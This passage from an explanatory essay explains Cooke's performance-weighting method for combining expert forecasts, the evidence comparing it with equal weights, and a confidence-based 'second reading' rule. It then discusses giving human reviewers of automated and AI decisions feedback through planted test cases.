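3. Analysts count how often the true answers fell into each interval and calculate a score for statistical accuracy. This is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected shares by at least as much through bad luck. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.
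4. They also score informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates the probability in a narrow range.
5. They multiply the two scores. Experts below a cutoff for statistical accuracy get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product. Analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.
6. They use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the real questions.

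The statistical accuracy score comes from the quantity

2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where N is the number of test questions, s is the share of answers that fell into an interval, p is the expected share, and the sum covers all four intervals. Analysts convert the result into a probability with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The table shows three invented experts who answered 20 test questions. A perfect expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four intervals. The cutoff here is 0.05.

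| Expert | Answers in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 46% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 54% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0% |

Expert B gets more weight than A because B's narrower ranges make up for slightly worse calibration. Expert C's ranges are the narrowest, but only 12 of the 20 contain the true value, instead of the expected 18. This 60% hit rate is at the upper end of what Russo and Schoemaker found among professionals, so many of the people they tested would have had almost no influence on a panel like this.

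Suppose the real question is how likely a dam repair is to cost more than $10 million, and the experts answer 30%, 20% and 1%. The weighted forecast is about 25%, while the simple average is 17%.

The weights are less reliable when the test has few questions. Cooke calculates that on five questions, an expert with a true hit rate of 60% has a 24% chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated one. With ten questions, the chance falls to 14%.

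### Performance weights or equal weights

Giving every expert the same weight is much simpler, and researchers disagree about whether performance weights are more accurate. Performance weights will do well on the questions used to calculate them, so a fair comparison needs other questions. The real questions often take years to resolve, so researchers usually calculate the weights from some of the test questions and check them on the rest. Cooke describes an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues that did this for 62 studies, splitting the test questions in every possible way. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 45 of the studies, and their score was about 2.5 times as high on average.

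Robert Clemen had found a smaller advantage for performance weights by leaving out one question at a time and using the others to set the weights. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used variations on this method twice. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

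Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%, and the coin lands on each side equally often. Both experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If we leave out one tail, heads are one ahead, and the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, so the missing tail gets a probability of 32%. The reverse happens when we leave out a head. The weights are therefore always tested on a question where the expert they favour did worse.

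The coin example is convincing evidence of the bias, but it doesn't show how large the true advantage is. Eggstaff and colleagues' comparison also uses the score that performance weights are designed to maximise. Cooke invented the method, so this account of the critics' results is not neutral.

The distance between a panel's central estimate and the truth is easier to interpret. In 49 studies since 2006, Cooke reports an average error of 2.2 times the true value with performance weights and 3.8 times with equal weights. But Cooke also shows that a few very large errors dominate these averages, so the difference may depend on a small number of questions. Averaging the experts' best guesses gave an average error of more than 1,400 times the true value. Combining full probability distributions instead of best guesses therefore seems to matter much more than how the experts are weighted.

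Cooke also examined agreement in 40 larger panels and found that it did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges contained and missed the same answers as their colleagues' tended to score better in panels that were well calibrated overall, and worse in panels that were poorly calibrated. This is partly automatic, since agreeing with people who are usually wrong means usually being wrong too. But it confirms that an organisation needs to know whether its experts are accurate before it can learn anything from their agreement.

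### Taking a second reading

Some methods don't require known answers. Litvinova and colleagues suggest that experts who are unsure about a case should judge it again later and, if their two answers differ, keep the one they were more confident in. Repeating confident judgments would achieve little because experts rarely change them.

Their model of repeated readings shows when keeping the more confident reading should work. Suppose an expert samples five cues, each with a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. When two readings conflict, one is right, so always keeping the first would be correct half the time. The right reading usually has more cues in its favour, so the expert is more confident in it. Keeping the more confident reading, and tossing a coin if they tie, would be correct about 74% of the time. If each cue has only a 30% chance of pointing to the right answer, the wrong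 reading usually has more support, and the same rule would be correct only 26% of the time.

In the mammogram and spine data, the rule was more accurate than choosing at random between conflicting readings. It improved on the first reading for images that most experts had read correctly. For images that most had misread, the model predicted that the rule would reduce accuracy, but it made no difference. With the spine images, the rule did no better than always keeping the second reading, probably because second readings were generally more accurate.

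A more serious weakness is that the rule does not catch confident errors. An expert who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look again and would probably repeat the mistake. The French doctors in the headache study, for example, were about 84% confident on average when they missed an emergency. Experts can't tell from their own confidence which cases mislead them, so an organisation has to compare their answers with outcomes to find out.

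### Using these methods with reviewers

Reviewers of automated decisions often get little feedback, but researchers have tried giving them some. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more hidden defects in an AI agent's code after learning how their first programs had performed, though practice may explain part of the improvement. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists practised with an AI beforehand but still gave its evidence too little weight.

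An organisation can give reviewers feedback by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary work. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they noticed them. Experiments on automation bias also use deliberate errors, usually to measure reviewers' performance rather than train them.

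The test cases for reviewers should include correct decisions as well as errors, because someone who overrules everything will catch every planted error. The test also needs enough cases. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 40% to 80% of 20 planted errors, but would usually catch between 50% and 70% of 100. Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, as visible failures seemed to do in the programming experiment, so reviewers may do better on the test than in their normal work.

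It is less clear how well the other methods would work for reviewers. Sieck and Arkes tested enhanced feedback on people who were new to the task and could choose whether to consult the equation, whereas reviewers have to check a system's decisions. The experts on Cooke's panels estimate unknown quantities, but the same kind of test could help an organisation decide whose objections to a system should count most. Any trial should measure the accuracy of the final decisions as well as the reviewers' confidence, since feedback can make reviewers less confident overall without helping them recognise the system's errors.
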